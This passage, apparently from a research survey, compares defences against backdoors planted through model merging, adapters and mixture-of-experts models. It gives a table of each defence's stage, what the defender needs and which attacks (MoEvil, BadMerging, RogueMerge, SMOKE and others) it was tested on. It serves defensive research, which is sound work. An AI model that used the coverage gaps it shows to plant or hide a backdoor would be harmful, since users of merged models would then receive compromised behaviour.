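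The defences in the table rarely overlap in what they cover. Yang et al. and Pawlak et al. developed masking and subtraction on image classifiers, while RogueMerge, Merge Hijacking and SMOKE target language models. The table lists results against MoEvil only for the two defences that the MoEvil paper tested, and it lists no results against MergeBackdoor.

| Defence | Stage | What the defender needs | Attacks tested |
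|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test of adapters | Before combining | Base model, labelled task examples, a few clean adapters | Two triggers in single adapters |
| Averaging with other models | During merging | Several models with the same architecture and task | Five ordinary text backdoors; SMOKE |
| Masking (DAM) | During merging | All parts, unlabelled data for every task | TrojViT and BadViT; BadMerging only alongside TrojViT |
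| Subtracting a known backdoor | During merging | Base model, any training dataset | BadMerging and a strengthened version, in single-task merges |
| Norm clipping | During merging | The task vectors | RogueMerge |
| Choosing merging weights with safety data | During merging | Safety data | TrojanMerge |
| Defensive expert | While building a mixture | Harmful requests, training of one expert | MoEvil; an expert with harmful fine-tuning |
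| Safety training for the router | After building a mixture | Router weights, pairs of safer and less safe answers | MoEvil |
| SafeMoE | During later fine-tuning | A safe original model, control of training | Harmful fine-tuning of whole models |
| LoRA-Patch | In use | Trusted base model, internal activations | Five backdoors in single adapters |
| Paraphrasing and CleanGen | In use | A second language model | Merge Hijacking |
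| BEAT and ConfGuard | In use | The running model's responses and token probabilities | SMOKE |
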